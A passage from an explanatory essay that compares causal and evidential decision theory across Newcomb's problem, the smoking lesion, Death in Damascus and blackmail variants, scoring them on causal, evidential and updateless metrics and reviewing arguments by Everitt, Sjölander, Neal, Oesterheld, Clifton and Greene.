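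EDT also has to be made more precise before it can be scored over time. Everitt and colleagues find two natural versions of it. In the first, the agent treats only her next action as evidence, and in the second, her entire future policy. They show the difference with an extended version of the parasite problem, in which the agent may meet a kitten later but can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent of the second kind knows that she would not pet a kitten if she met one, so she takes this as evidence that she is healthy and skips the doctor. An agent of the first kind doesn't have this evidence until she meets a kitten, so she pays for the test.

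These two versions correspond to two evidential metrics, which can rank the same pair of agents differently. The causal side does not divide in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the next action and intervening on the whole future policy give the same probabilities for what the agent observes next, because an intervention on a later act provides no evidence about anything earlier.

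### Beliefs that shift during deliberation

The proof also assumes that the agent's probabilities stay the same while she decides. In Newcomb's problem it doesn't matter if they change, since two-boxing has the higher causal score at every prior. But it matters in Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper popularized. A man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death perfectly predicts where he will be. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, surviving is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000.

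Let *q* be the man's probability that Death will be in Damascus. His causal scores are

Staying: 1,000,000(1 − q)

Fleeing: 1,000,000q − 1,000

If the man expects to stay in Damascus, he thinks Death will be there, so *q* is high and fleeing has the higher causal score. Once he has decided to flee to Aleppo, he thinks Death will be there instead, and staying scores higher. To say that CDT maximises the causal score, we would have to specify which of these beliefs we use to calculate it.

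A procedure proposed by James Joyce lets the man's beliefs move until neither act looks better. This happens when

2,000,000q = 1,001,000, so q = 0.5005

Both acts then have a causal score of 499,500, and the CDT agent may do either. An EDT agent stays, because Death will find him anyway and staying saves $1,000. If the CDT agent flees, the two procedures choose different acts but tie on the causal metric, while EDT leads by 1,000 on the other two. Uniqueness fails again, this time because of the agent's own deliberation rather than a carefully chosen predictor.

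Yudkowsky and Soares add a third option. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin and use it to choose his city, which gives him a 50% chance of escaping Death. Given the beliefs Joyce's procedure produces, buying the coin has a causal score of 499,499, so a CDT agent refuses it. An EDT agent buys it, because his other options give him no chance of surviving. CDT therefore scores one dollar higher than EDT on the causal metric, but about half a million lower on the evidential and updateless metrics.

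Sequential choices and shifting beliefs can also occur together, as in "Newcomb insurance", a variant of Newcomb's problem that Neal discusses. He finds that CDT's choice can become unstable if the predictor works by simulating people's thoughts, but he thinks there are reasonable ways to resolve the instability and that they lead to a sensible decision.

### Adding the two problems together

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion. If each occurs once and we add up the scores, the totals are:

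| Metric | CDT | EDT | One-boxing and smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Evidential | −880,000 | 882,000 | 99,000 |
| Updateless | −488,000 | 490,000 | 491,000 |

CDT leads EDT by 2,000 on the causal metric. EDT leads CDT by 1,762,000 on the evidential metric and by 978,000 on the updateless one. An agent who one-boxes and smokes does best on the updateless metric, but trails CDT by 1,000 on the causal metric and EDT by 783,000 on the evidential one.

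EDT's updateless total is higher only because its win in Newcomb's problem is so much larger than its loss in the lesion. If there are *n* Newcomb problems and *m* lesion problems, its lead is

979,000n − 1,000m

With a hundred lesion problems for every Newcomb problem, EDT still leads by 879,000. The two procedures tie at 979 to one. Above that ratio CDT leads, by 1,021,000 at 2,000 to one. The ratio can't change the order on the other two metrics, because CDT wins both problems on the causal metric and EDT wins both on the evidential one. Problems like the medicine don't affect the order on any metric, since both procedures score the same in them.

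An overall updateless ranking therefore needs a weight for each problem and a common scale for the stakes. If smoking were worth 100,000 instead of 1,000, an EDT agent would still abstain, but CDT would score higher overall once there were ten lesion problems for each Newcomb problem. Counting wins and ignoring their size would avoid both difficulties, but CDT and EDT would then tie with one win each.

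People disagree about how often these problems occur, which makes it hard to weight them by frequency. Everitt and colleagues think Newcomb-like problems are fairly common, citing spouses who judge whether their partners will be faithful and employers who judge whether their staff can be trusted. On their account, such a problem requires only that an act be correlated with something it doesn't cause. The lesion problem also meets this requirement, so a count of such cases would not tell us how many favour EDT on the updateless metric. We would also have to know how many involve another person responding to the agent's policy, as a spouse who notices signs of character probably does.

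Ahmed, by contrast, called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, even with a predictor that is 90% accurate. Neal quotes this remark and disagrees, arguing that an ordinary predictor could use statistical patterns in people's choices to predict well enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. But he accepts that practical, ethical and financial obstacles will probably keep anyone from ever setting up the game.

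The lesion problem may deserve even less weight. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation requires people who decide in some other way, and the EDT agent must not know that she differs from them. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If we follow that advice and score only Newcomb's problem, EDT wins on the updateless metric and no weights are needed.

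## Whether acts or whole procedures are being scored

The causal and evidential metrics score a procedure only by the act it chooses. But a procedure can also be connected to the outcome in ways that don't involve the act. A predictor may notice how someone reasons, or a lesion may change how people reason as well as making them ill. We can account for these connections by conditioning or intervening on the procedure instead of the act, and this sometimes changes which procedure scores highest.

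### Four quantities

Write D for the procedure an agent follows and A, as before, for her act. There are four averages we could use:

Conditioning on the act: E[U | A = a]

Conditioning on the procedure: E[U | D = d]

Intervening on the act: E[U | do(A = a)]

Intervening on the procedure: E[U | do(D = d)]

A different study would measure each average. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the two studies for acts. To condition on the act, researchers would watch people play and record what they take and what they win. To intervene on the act, they would tell players which boxes to take, choosing the boxes at random in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. The studies for procedures would be similar. To condition on the procedure, researchers would find existing followers of CDT and EDT and compare their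 winnings. To intervene on it, they would train randomly chosen people in one theory or the other before the predictor examined them.

A "mechanised" causal graph gives each variable a second node for the rule that governs it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule influences both her act and how the predictor makes the forecast. Conditioning on the act therefore changes the probability of each forecast, while intervening on the act does not. Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues use these three operations to define EDT, CDT and FDT respectively.

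Their decision rule is a policy, such as "take one box", whereas a procedure such as EDT yields a policy only when we combine it with the agent's beliefs. Setting the policy in advance gives the updateless metric. Setting the procedure in advance gives the same score if the procedure affects anything only through the policy it yields.

In Newcomb's problem, it makes little difference whether we condition on the act or on the procedure. Suppose that half the players follow CDT and half follow EDT, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each group. All the CDT followers take both boxes and all the EDT followers take one, so the average payoffs are 11,000 and 990,000 either way. In the smoking lesion, conditioning on the act and conditioning on the procedure can give opposite rankings.

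### If the lesion affects only the desire to smoke

Neal distinguishes two ways the lesion could make people smoke. It could make them want to smoke, or it could change the rule they use to decide.

The first example uses the desire version, with a population of a million. All but 2,000 people simply act on their cravings, and because carriers have more cravings, about nine in ten smokers have the lesion. Of the remaining 2,000, 1,000 follow CDT and 1,000 follow EDT. The lesion doesn't influence which theory people follow, so 500 people in each group have it. Both groups know the population figures but ignore their own cravings, so the CDT followers smoke and the EDT followers abstain.

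On average, 495 of the carriers in each group get cancer, and so do 5 of the others. Half of each group therefore gets cancer, and the averages are:

CDT followers: −500,000 + 1,000 = −499,000

EDT followers: −500,000

CDT leads by 1,000 if we condition on the procedure, but EDT leads by about 783,000 if we condition on the act in the same population. The average for smokers is low because most of them smoke out of a craving that the lesion causes. The CDT followers smoke because their theory recommends it, and they are no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion.

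This example works only if some people follow neither theory. Sjölander points out that if everyone followed CDT or EDT, a person's theory and beliefs would determine whether she smoked, so the lesion could influence smoking only by changing her theory or beliefs. The EDT followers must also fail to apply what they know about themselves. An EDT follower who realised that her theory, not a craving, would determine her choice would have no reason to treat smoking as bad news.

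### If the lesion affects which procedure people follow

Neal tells a story to show that the lesion could change people's decision rule instead. Everyone mistakenly believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted to avoid cancer much more, and some people smoked while others refrained. Researchers later discovered a real correlation. A randomized trial showed that smoking was harmless, and interviews found that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires. The only remaining explanation is that something affects both the risk of cancer and the way people make decisions. Neal admits that the story is implausible, but thinks it is not much less plausible than the usual one.

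Suppose half the population follows each theory, and 90% of CDT followers and 10% of EDT followers have the lesion. The CDT followers smoke and average −891,000, while the EDT followers abstain and average −108,000. Conditioning on the procedure now puts EDT ahead by 783,000, but intervening on it still puts CDT ahead by 1,000, because teaching someone CDT does not give her the lesion.

| Quantity | Newcomb's problem | Lesion affects desire | Lesion affects procedure |
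|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | EDT, by 979,000 | EDT, by 783,000 | EDT, by 783,000 |
| Conditioning on the procedure | EDT, by 979,000 | CDT, by 1,000 | EDT, by 783,000 |
| Intervening on the act | CDT, by 1,000 | CDT, by 1,000 | CDT, by 1,000 |
| Intervening on the procedure | EDT, by 979,000 | CDT, by 1,000 | CDT, by 1,000 |

The first column assumes a predictor who studies how players reason.

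Conditioning on the procedure can even separate two procedures that recommend the same act. In the medicine example, CDT and EDT both recommend the medicine, which gives robust patients a 0.95 chance of recovery and delicate patients a 0.65 chance. Suppose that 80% of CDT followers happen to be robust, but only 20% of EDT followers. With 1,000 for recovery and −50 for the taste, the averages are:

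CDT followers: (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65) × 1,000 − 50 = 840

EDT followers: (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65) × 1,000 − 50 = 660

CDT leads by 180, although everyone in both groups made the same choice. An insurer can learn from this average how well each theory's followers do, but it can't be used to decide which theory to follow, because switching from EDT to CDT would not make a delicate patient robust.

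Neal thinks it is rational to smoke in both versions of the lesion problem. He compares the decision-rule version to noticing that people who make what you consider good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones. You would hardly try to protect yourself by deciding badly. He also thinks a smoker who gets cancer in this version can still say that she had the lesion through no fault of her own.

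Neal is less sure that she could tell a non-smoker "you could have done better". In his story, people without the lesion tend not to reason in the way that leads to smoking, so the non-smoker could have done better only with an unusual effort. He acknowledges that these are intuitive judgements, which an evidentialist may not share. He challenges evidentialists who would smoke if the lesion affected desire but abstain if it affected the decision rule. They need to explain why their reason for smoking in the first case doesn't apply in the second.

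### When the tickle defence works

The usual explanation is Eells's tickle defence, which Ahmed also supports. On this view, an EDT agent who notices her craving already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would give her, so she smokes. CDT and EDT then tie, unless we condition on the procedure and the followers of the two theories differ in some other way.

The defence requires that the lesion influence smoking only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she know those beliefs and desires well enough. In the earlier example, every carrier has the craving, and nobody without it smokes. Suppose people misread their own feelings one time in a hundred. Among those who believe they have the craving, all the smokers actually have it, and 90% of them have the lesion. But some of the abstainers have misread themselves and don't have the lesion, so the share of carriers among the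 abstainers falls to 83.3%, and their cancer rate to 82.6%.

Smoking now raises the agent's estimate of her risk by 6.6 percentage points. This lowers her expected utility by about 66,000, far more than the 1,000 she gains from smoking, so EDT recommends abstaining. It recommends smoking only if people misread their cravings less than about once in 7,000 times. The error rate must be this low because cancer is a thousand times as bad as smoking is good. If that ratio were smaller, EDT would recommend smoking even if people misread their cravings somewhat more often.

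The defence also fails if the lesion acts through the decision rule, since the agent may then have nothing to notice before she decides. Ahmed considers this possibility absurd in any realistic case. He argues that the lesion would also have to cause smoking in people who have never heard of its link with cancer. CDT and EDT agree about what such people should do, so the lesion must influence them through something other than the theory they follow, most plausibly their desires.

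Neal replies that this argument assumes a population in which some people don't know the facts. In his story everyone knows them, so differences in knowledge can't explain who smokes. Ahmed's argument also doesn't rule out a lesion that mostly causes cravings but slightly affects how people decide. In that case, the remaining correlation may be enough for EDT to recommend abstaining. With the numbers used here, a difference of just over a tenth of a percentage point in the share of carriers is enough.

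Eells also objected that the lesion can influence a rational person's beliefs and desires but not which decision rule she uses, because every rational person uses the correct one. Neal answers that this requires everyone to have worked out which rule is correct. Thoughtful people who try hard to be rational can still disagree about decision theory, as decades of argument over Newcomb's problem have shown. Neal also notes that Ahmed himself, writing about the prisoner's dilemma, argued that the tickle defence can fail if a common cause affects how people deliberate.

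The defence therefore works for a particular kind of lesion and an agent with very good self-knowledge, but it doesn't establish that EDT always recommends smoking. Ahmed remarked that someone who can sense the craving is not facing a smoking lesion problem, and Neal agrees that cases where the theories disagree are more useful. Neal also doubts that the craving explains why nearly everyone thinks the agent should smoke. He suspects that people see that smoking is harmless in the example, which is CDT's reason for smoking, and that evidentialists found another reason afterwards.

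### Imposing a procedure on a population

Sjölander argues that E[U | A = a] and E[U | do(A = a)] compare acts rather than score decision theories, because neither quantity refers to the theory that produced the act. He also objects to judging each theory by its own formula, since a meaningful comparison needs one metric for all theories, whatever their internal reasoning.

The causal and evidential metrics meet the demand for a common standard, because each applies the same formula to CDT and EDT. Both score a theory only by the act it recommends, leaving out any other effects the theory might have. If following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy, this would not lower CDT's score on either metric.

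Sjölander's own metric does count such effects. It is E[U | do(D = d)], the average utility that would result if an official made everyone follow theory d, which he writes as E(U(d)). In his model, an agent's background factors determine everything about her, including the theory she follows and her beliefs about the population. The theory and those beliefs determine what she does.

His theorem that no theory with a single recommendation for everybody can beat CDT rests on two assumptions. The first is that followers of each theory have correct beliefs about the average their theory uses. EDT followers know the value of E[U | A = a], and CDT followers know the value of E[U | do(A = a)], though they may be wrong about other things. The second is that a theory affects utility only through the act it recommends.

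Everyone who follows EDT has the same correct figures and therefore chooses the same act, so the theorem covers EDT, and EDT can at best tie with CDT.

In the smoking lesion, the scores are −499,000 for CDT and −500,000 for EDT. These scores hold whether the lesion affects desires or decision rules, because the official's intervention overrides the lesion's influence on which theory people follow. Under these assumptions, Sjölander's metric always gives the same score as the causal metric, so his objection to scoring acts changes the scores only if an assumption fails.

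The assumption that agents have correct beliefs creates a problem for EDT. If the official makes everyone follow EDT, nobody smokes, so there is no longer an average for smokers that anyone could be right about. The EDT followers must be relying on figures from before the intervention. Sjölander acknowledges a "touch of circularity" here, but replies that an agent's beliefs cause her act and that the facts may then turn out to match those beliefs. This could happen in a mixed population, but not in one where everybody abstains. The problem doesn't change CDT's score, however, and EDT followers without those earlier figures could at best tie with CDT by smoking.

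Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, does at least as well as every other theory under both assumptions, because having correct beliefs then means each agent knows exactly how each act would turn out for her. In the lesion problem used here, smoking adds 1,000 for everybody, so personal decision theory also recommends smoking and ties with CDT.

### Why Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption

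In Newcomb's problem, the theory an agent follows may affect both her act and the forecast. If it affects the forecast, it affects what is in the opaque box other than through her choice, and Sjölander's proof no longer applies.

The threshold given earlier for CDT to do better follows from the two theories' scores. Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one, and let *f*(d) be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when the official has made people follow theory d. A CDT follower always gets *x*, and she gets *z* if the predictor wrongly expected her to take one box. An EDT follower gets *z* if the predictor correctly expected this, and otherwise gets nothing:

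CDT: x + z(1 − f(CDT))

EDT: z(1 − f(EDT))

Write Δ for f(CDT) − f(EDT), which is how much the change from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. Subtracting EDT's score from CDT's gives *x* − *z*Δ, so CDT does better when

Δ < x/z

With a 99% accurate predictor who responds to the theory people follow, Δ is 0.98 and *x*/*z* is 0.001, so EDT scores far higher than CDT.

Lewis's condition for EDT to recommend one-boxing looks almost the same, but it requires only that the *correlation* between act and forecast exceed 0.001. On Sjölander's metric, one-boxing scores higher only if the *causal effect* of the theory on the forecast exceeds 0.001.

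Sjölander assumes that the predictor finds theories with the same recommendation equally easy to predict, but mentions that this could be false. Suppose followers of CDT and of personal decision theory all take both boxes, but the predictor foresees this for 99% of the CDT followers and only 90% of the others. CDT followers would then average 11,000 and the others 101,000. A metric based only on people's acts or policies could not account for the difference.

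Sjölander also considers theories that tell people to choose at random. The best of these depends on how the forecast responds to the probability of taking both boxes. For example, suppose the predictor identifies the act that each player is more likely to choose, and is right about this 99% of the time. A theory that told people to take both boxes with probability 0.49 would average

0.49 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,490

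That is 490 more than EDT. Nozick ruled out such strategies by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal sees no good reason for the restriction, although he thinks players of the standard game have no reason to randomise.

### One person's procedure or everyone's

An intervention on the procedure can change how one person decides or how everybody does. Which one it changes makes no difference if the predictor judges each player separately, but it matters a great deal in what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, where the predictor makes the same forecast for all players. If a sample shows that most people would take one box, she puts the million in everybody's opaque box, and otherwise she leaves them all empty. Suppose the players know that either 90% or 10% of people take one box and consider both possibilities equally likely.

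A player who thinks she is typical can treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. Suppose the probability that most people take one box is 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. EDT then values one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Yet whatever the majority does, two-boxers in that population get 1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal observes that the argument from riches fails here, since either everybody gets the million or nobody does.

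Changing one player's theory from CDT to EDT would not change the majority, so it would cost her 1,000. But suppose an official made everyone follow the same theory before the predictor took her sample. Everyone would take one box and win 1,000,000 under EDT, but would take both and win 1,000 under CDT, a difference of 999,000. Neal concludes that an individual player should take both boxes. The official's comparison does not contradict this, because a player deciding only for herself does not control what everyone else does.

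The prisoner's dilemma between twins, described earlier, raises a similar question. Defecting is better if an intervention changes only one twin's policy. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that if both twins run the same program, an intervention could instead change how the shared source code works wherever it runs, which makes cooperating better. They call this kind of influence, which FDT uses, logical rather than physical.

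Sjölander's theorems don't settle either game. His model assumes that people act independently of each other, and he leaves interactions between agents for future research.

### Conditioning on the next action or the whole plan

The two versions of EDT that Everitt and colleagues define for a series of choices, which condition on the next action or on the whole plan, can also give the same plan different values. One of their examples is a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, they calculate these values:

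| Plan | Condition on next action | Condition on whole plan | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

An agent who conditions only on her next action expects to find the million half the time, because looking is not evidence about what is in the box. She therefore values looking and then taking one box at 500,000. If she conditions on the whole plan, taking one box later is evidence that the box is full, and she values the plan at 990,000.

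She can't carry out that plan, though, because either version of EDT recommends taking both boxes once she has looked. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still want to follow later, so both kinds of EDT agent choose not to look, and then take one box. A CDT agent is indifferent to looking and takes both boxes.

In the extended parasite problem, the two versions disagree about whether to see the doctor. The visit lowers utility by 4, and being ill lowers it by 10. According to Everitt and colleagues, skipping the doctor and leaving any kitten alone has an expected utility of about −4.3 for an agent who conditions on her next action, and about −3.5 for one who conditions on her whole plan.

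The figure of −3.5 depends on how the model treats agents who fall ill without meeting a kitten. These agents still take a meaningless second action, and half of them take each option. Conditioning on a plan that specifies this action therefore removes half of them from the average. If we keep them all, skipping the doctor is worth about −5.1, and this agent sees the doctor too.

We can restore the disagreement by assuming that people have a fixed disposition towards kittens, whether or not they ever meet one. If 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people are disposed to pet kittens, only 20% of those disposed to leave them alone have the parasite. An agent who treats her disposition to leave kittens alone as evidence values skipping the doctor at −2. She may be making a mistake, since her disposition doesn't cure her. If we intervene on the disposition instead, half of the people we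 change have the parasite, and skipping the doctor has an average value of −5 for them, not counting any pleasure from petting.

Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT does not split into two versions in this way. Their proof is compatible with Newcomb's problem, where CDT scores higher when we intervene on the act and EDT scores higher when we intervene on the procedure. Their intervention on a plan sets only the agent's future actions and leaves the hidden state unchanged, whereas an intervention on the procedure can change what is in the box only if it comes before the forecast.

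A CDT agent would pay to bring about such a change herself, as with the binding offer described earlier. In Everitt and colleagues' version, she pays $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes, and ends up with $700,000. An EDT agent expects $990,000 from taking one box without the contract, so she refuses to buy it.

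## Whether any metric is neutral

Caspar Oesterheld argues in the blog post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that there is no agreed way to tell whether one theory did better than another, even on a single problem. He suspects that finding such a metric is "decision theory-complete", meaning that it is probably just as hard as settling on a theory. He adds that it is fairly easy to match plausible metrics with plausible theories.

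Each metric used here corresponds to a decision theory. If a metric gives every act a number, then "choose the act with the highest number" is a decision theory. The causal metric yields CDT, the evidential metric yields EDT, and the updateless metric yields a version of CDT that sets its policy in advance. Conversely, a theory's formula for expected utility is already a way to score acts. This is why the causal and evidential metrics rank CDT and EDT in opposite orders when the theories disagree about a one-off choice.

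Everyone can see how much utility a player gets, but to say whether she did well we have to compare it with something. Suppose she takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000. A causalist compares the $1,000 with $0, which is what she would have got by taking only the opaque box. An evidentialist compares it with $990,000, the average for people who take one box.

Oesterheld's claim is too strong if it covers every problem. Anyone who declines the medicine in the earlier example scores worse on all three metrics. The metrics can also agree when CDT and EDT act differently, if the problem involves a series of choices. EDT scores $0.20 higher than CDT on all three metrics in the two-day version of the seller's offer, and CDT scores higher on all three in Wells's game with the light. The claim holds for the two problems scored here, where the metrics disagree.

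### Eight meanings of "better"

The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further than Oesterheld and denies that there is a fact about which decision theory is best. Its main reason is that "better" has at least eight meanings, which can favour different theories. The post compares the dispute to an argument over the best programming language.

The post illustrates the difficulty with someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. According to "Floating Decision Theory", she should float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but that doesn't count in the theory's favor, because she cannot float. Newcomb's problem, according to the post, raises a similar difficulty. If the predictor can foresee that a player will take both boxes, then in one sense she could not have taken only one. We have to pretend that she could, and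 there are several ways to do that.

The table shows five of the eight meanings and the winners under each, calculated from the numbers used here. The post names winners only for the first two.

| What we compare | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| A miracle at the moment of choice makes the agent act as the theory recommends | CDT, by 1,000 | CDT, by 1,000 |
| Actual agents who act as the theory recommends | EDT, by 979,000 | EDT, by 783,000 |
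| Actual agents who apply the theory | EDT, by 979,000 | Depends on the lesion |
| A miracle when the agent comes into being makes her someone who acts this way | EDT, by 979,000 | CDT, by 1,000 |
| Programmers who accept the theory build the agent | Tie | Tie |

A miracle at the moment of choice is equivalent to the do-operator, so that row gives the causal metric. Comparing actual agents by their acts gives the evidential metric, on which, according to the post, EDT succeeds essentially by definition. The early miracle gives the updateless metric. If we compare actual agents by the theory they apply, the result in the smoking lesion depends on whether the lesion affects people's desires or their decision rule, as explained in the previous section.

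The last row is a tie because a programmer who accepts CDT and one who accepts EDT would write the same program, even though the two theories recommend different actions in these problems. As noted earlier, a programmer who accepts CDT would build a machine that takes one box. She would also let it smoke. A programmer who accepts EDT would do the same, provided her choice of design is no evidence about whether her machine will have the lesion.

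The other three meanings are variations on these. One uses the early miracle to make the agent apply a theory, another concerns which theory her programming inclines her to adopt, and the last compares programmers by the choices their agents prefer. To separate such meanings, the post describes imaginary demons who punish agents for adopting a theory, for applying one, or because their programmers adopted one.

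One commenter on the post objected that the falling example misses the point of a decision theory, which is to handle whatever options the agent has. On this view, someone who suddenly remembers that she is wearing flying boots should float. Another compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People then had several useful ways of thinking about materials and might have concluded that none was best, but modern chemistry proved far more accurate and useful than any of them. A third replied that this comparison works only if the aim is to build useful agents, whereas many people who argue about decision theory want to know what they themselves should do.

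The post describes its case as strong but not a proof. It does establish that "which theory does better?" is several questions with different answers. Listing the question's meanings doesn't settle whether any of those answers also determines what a player should choose.

### Judging theories by their record

Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue in a forum post that we can't choose norms of rationality by picking the ones that "win". They consider four meanings of "winning" and find that none gives much guidance. They are mainly interested in how to act under deep uncertainty about the long-term future, but their arguments also apply to CDT and EDT.

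Winning could mean never taking a series of actions that is certain to leave you worse off than some alternative. Clifton and his co-author point out that very different procedures can meet this requirement. Arguments from sure losses show only that you must behave as if you had some set of probabilities and utilities. They don't show which probabilities to have, or that you must calculate with them.

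Some philosophers also doubt that a sure loss over time is always irrational. Brian Hedden, whose view the post mentions, treats a person on Monday and the same person on Tuesday as different decision-makers. On this view, the buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to escape Tuesday's sale resembles someone who pays to stop another person's bad purchase. Scoring both days together, which put EDT ahead on all three metrics, would combine the choices of two decision-makers.

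Winning could also mean doing well in the long run. Researchers who study learning often measure this by regret, the gap between what a strategy earned and what the best alternative would have earned. Someone who plays Newcomb's problem a hundred times and always takes one box earns $99,000,000 on average. If we hold the contents of each box fixed, taking both would have earned $1,000 more every time, so her regret is $100,000 and a two-boxer's is zero. If we instead let the predictor respond to the alternative strategy, the one-boxer has no regret and the two-boxer's average regret is $97,900,000. Whether CDT or EDT has less regret therefore depends on what we hold fixed.

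A simpler approach is to repeat whatever has worked well before, without asking how an alternative would have done. Psychologists call this the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, notes that we cannot test counterfactuals and shows, with a proof he calls trivial, that an agent who follows this rule in a series of Newcomb-like problems ends up following EDT. Someone who has tried both acts in Newcomb's problem many times will find that the average winnings from each act are close to its evidential score, so this way of judging success favours EDT from the start.

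Even then, we have to decide whose record to use. Suppose the lesion causes a yearly illness instead of a fatal cancer, and a woman alternates between years of smoking and years of abstaining. She either has the lesion throughout or never has it, so she is ill equally often in both kinds of year, and her smoking years are better by 1,000. She should smoke if we judge by her own record, but abstain if we pool everyone's records, because most smokers have the lesion and most abstainers don't.

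Clifton and his co-author argue that past success is a guide only when we have reason to think that whatever produced it is still at work. Going with your gut may be a good way to judge people but a bad way to pick stocks, and we need some idea of why before we can say which track record is relevant. In the woman's case, we must know how smoking, the lesion and the illness are connected, and then decide whether a mere correlation should count.

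### Whose losses count when a blackmailer writes

The last meaning of winning is agreement with our intuitions about particular cases. Clifton and his co-author mention *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), in which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein discuss how well decision theories perform. Someone might feel strongly that refusing to pay "wins" in Evidential Blackmail and favour CDT over EDT for that reason. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) cites the same paper as an example of using "why ain'cha rich?" against EDT.

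A simple problem of this type shows how the appeal to performance works. A homeowner has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether her house has them. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound. A CDT agent refuses, because paying doesn't remove termites.

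Suppose 1,000 homeowners follow each theory. Ten houses in each group have termites. Among the EDT followers, the 990 with sound houses receive letters and pay. Among the CDT followers, only the ten with termites receive letters, and they refuse. The average losses are:

| | EDT followers | CDT followers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $10,990 | $10,000 |
| People who receive a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

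Paying doesn't prevent any infestations and costs the EDT followers $990,000 in total, so averaging over everyone supports the intuition that refusing wins. But an evidentialist can insist on comparing people who have the same information, as Ahmed did with Arntzenius's bets. Among people who have a letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. An experiment with real homeowners would produce both rows of the table, so we would still have to choose which to use.

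### Greene's experiments

Greene wants to settle such disputes by experiment. He compares decision theorists to engineers, who invent procedures, and to scientists, who test them. A pharmacist tests a medicine by giving it to patients, controlling for other influences and seeing how many recover. Greene would test a decision theory in much the same way, but with imaginary experiments whose results we work out from the description of the problem.

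His idea of judging a rule by its results comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they agree. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and if they chose at random they would win only half the time. Most people choose heads, so pairs win more often than that. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational one, whatever its justification.

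Experiments on decisions face a difficulty that drug trials don't, because what someone should do depends on her beliefs, which may be false. Nozick described only an agent's confidence in the predictor, which doesn't determine how much anyone actually wins. Greene therefore constructs a situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and calculates the average results there. He thinks philosophers already do this implicitly when they claim that one-boxers tend to be richer.

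We still have to decide what the experiment varies. Greene uses James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The Friday before, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse. If the experiment varies your act and controls for everything the act doesn't cause, accepting leaves you $1,000 richer. But if it varies your decision theory, people whose theory tells them to refuse tend to have the million.

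Greene also describes an experiment for evidentialists that records the average result of each act without controlling the prediction. He calls it nonstandard because it measures a correlation rather than an effect, but he doubts that this would bother an evidentialist.

He concludes that, for anyone interested in causes, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether to test acts or decision theories. He prefers to test theories. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all stop people from reaching their goals, and he finds it odd to think of rationality as a further hindrance. If we remove the other differences, the people who do best should be the rational ones.

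This is a serious reason, but it isn't an experimental result. A causalist can accept every result of Greene's experiments and still say that a rational person sometimes does worse. Greene admits that this is the consistent position for anyone who judges acts by their effects.

### Before or after the prediction

Greene's distinction between acts and theories also omits a factor that the result depends on. The next table gives the average payoffs for several possible experiments, assuming that the predictor studies how players reason, that the lesion affects only desires, and that the opaque box is full half the time if the experimenter intervenes after the prediction.

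| Experiment | Newcomb: CDT | Newcomb: EDT | Lesion: CDT | Lesion: EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign acts after the prediction | 501,000 | 500,000 | −499,000 | −500,000 |
| Assign theories after the prediction | 501,000 | 500,000 | −499,000 | −500,000 |
| Bind people to acts before the prediction | 11,000 | 990,000 | −499,000 | −500,000 |
| Assign theories before the prediction | 11,000 | 990,000 | −499,000 | −500,000 |
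| Assign nothing and record acts | 11,000 | 990,000 | −891,000 | −108,000 |

In these problems, it makes no difference whether the experimenter assigns acts or theories. Assigning either after the prediction gives the causal scores, assigning either before it gives the updateless scores, and assigning neither gives the evidential scores.

Greene's rule for timing is to start the experiment when the thing it varies can first have an effect. For an act, this is the moment of choice, and for a theory, it is when the agent can adopt it, usually before the prediction. If the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born, nothing she adopts can affect it, so two-boxing does better by $1,000 in Greene's experiment. The updateless metric still favours one-boxing if some earlier influence on her policy would also have changed the forecast. Greene says that an experiment on such an influence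 would test whatever produces agents, not the agents' rationality.

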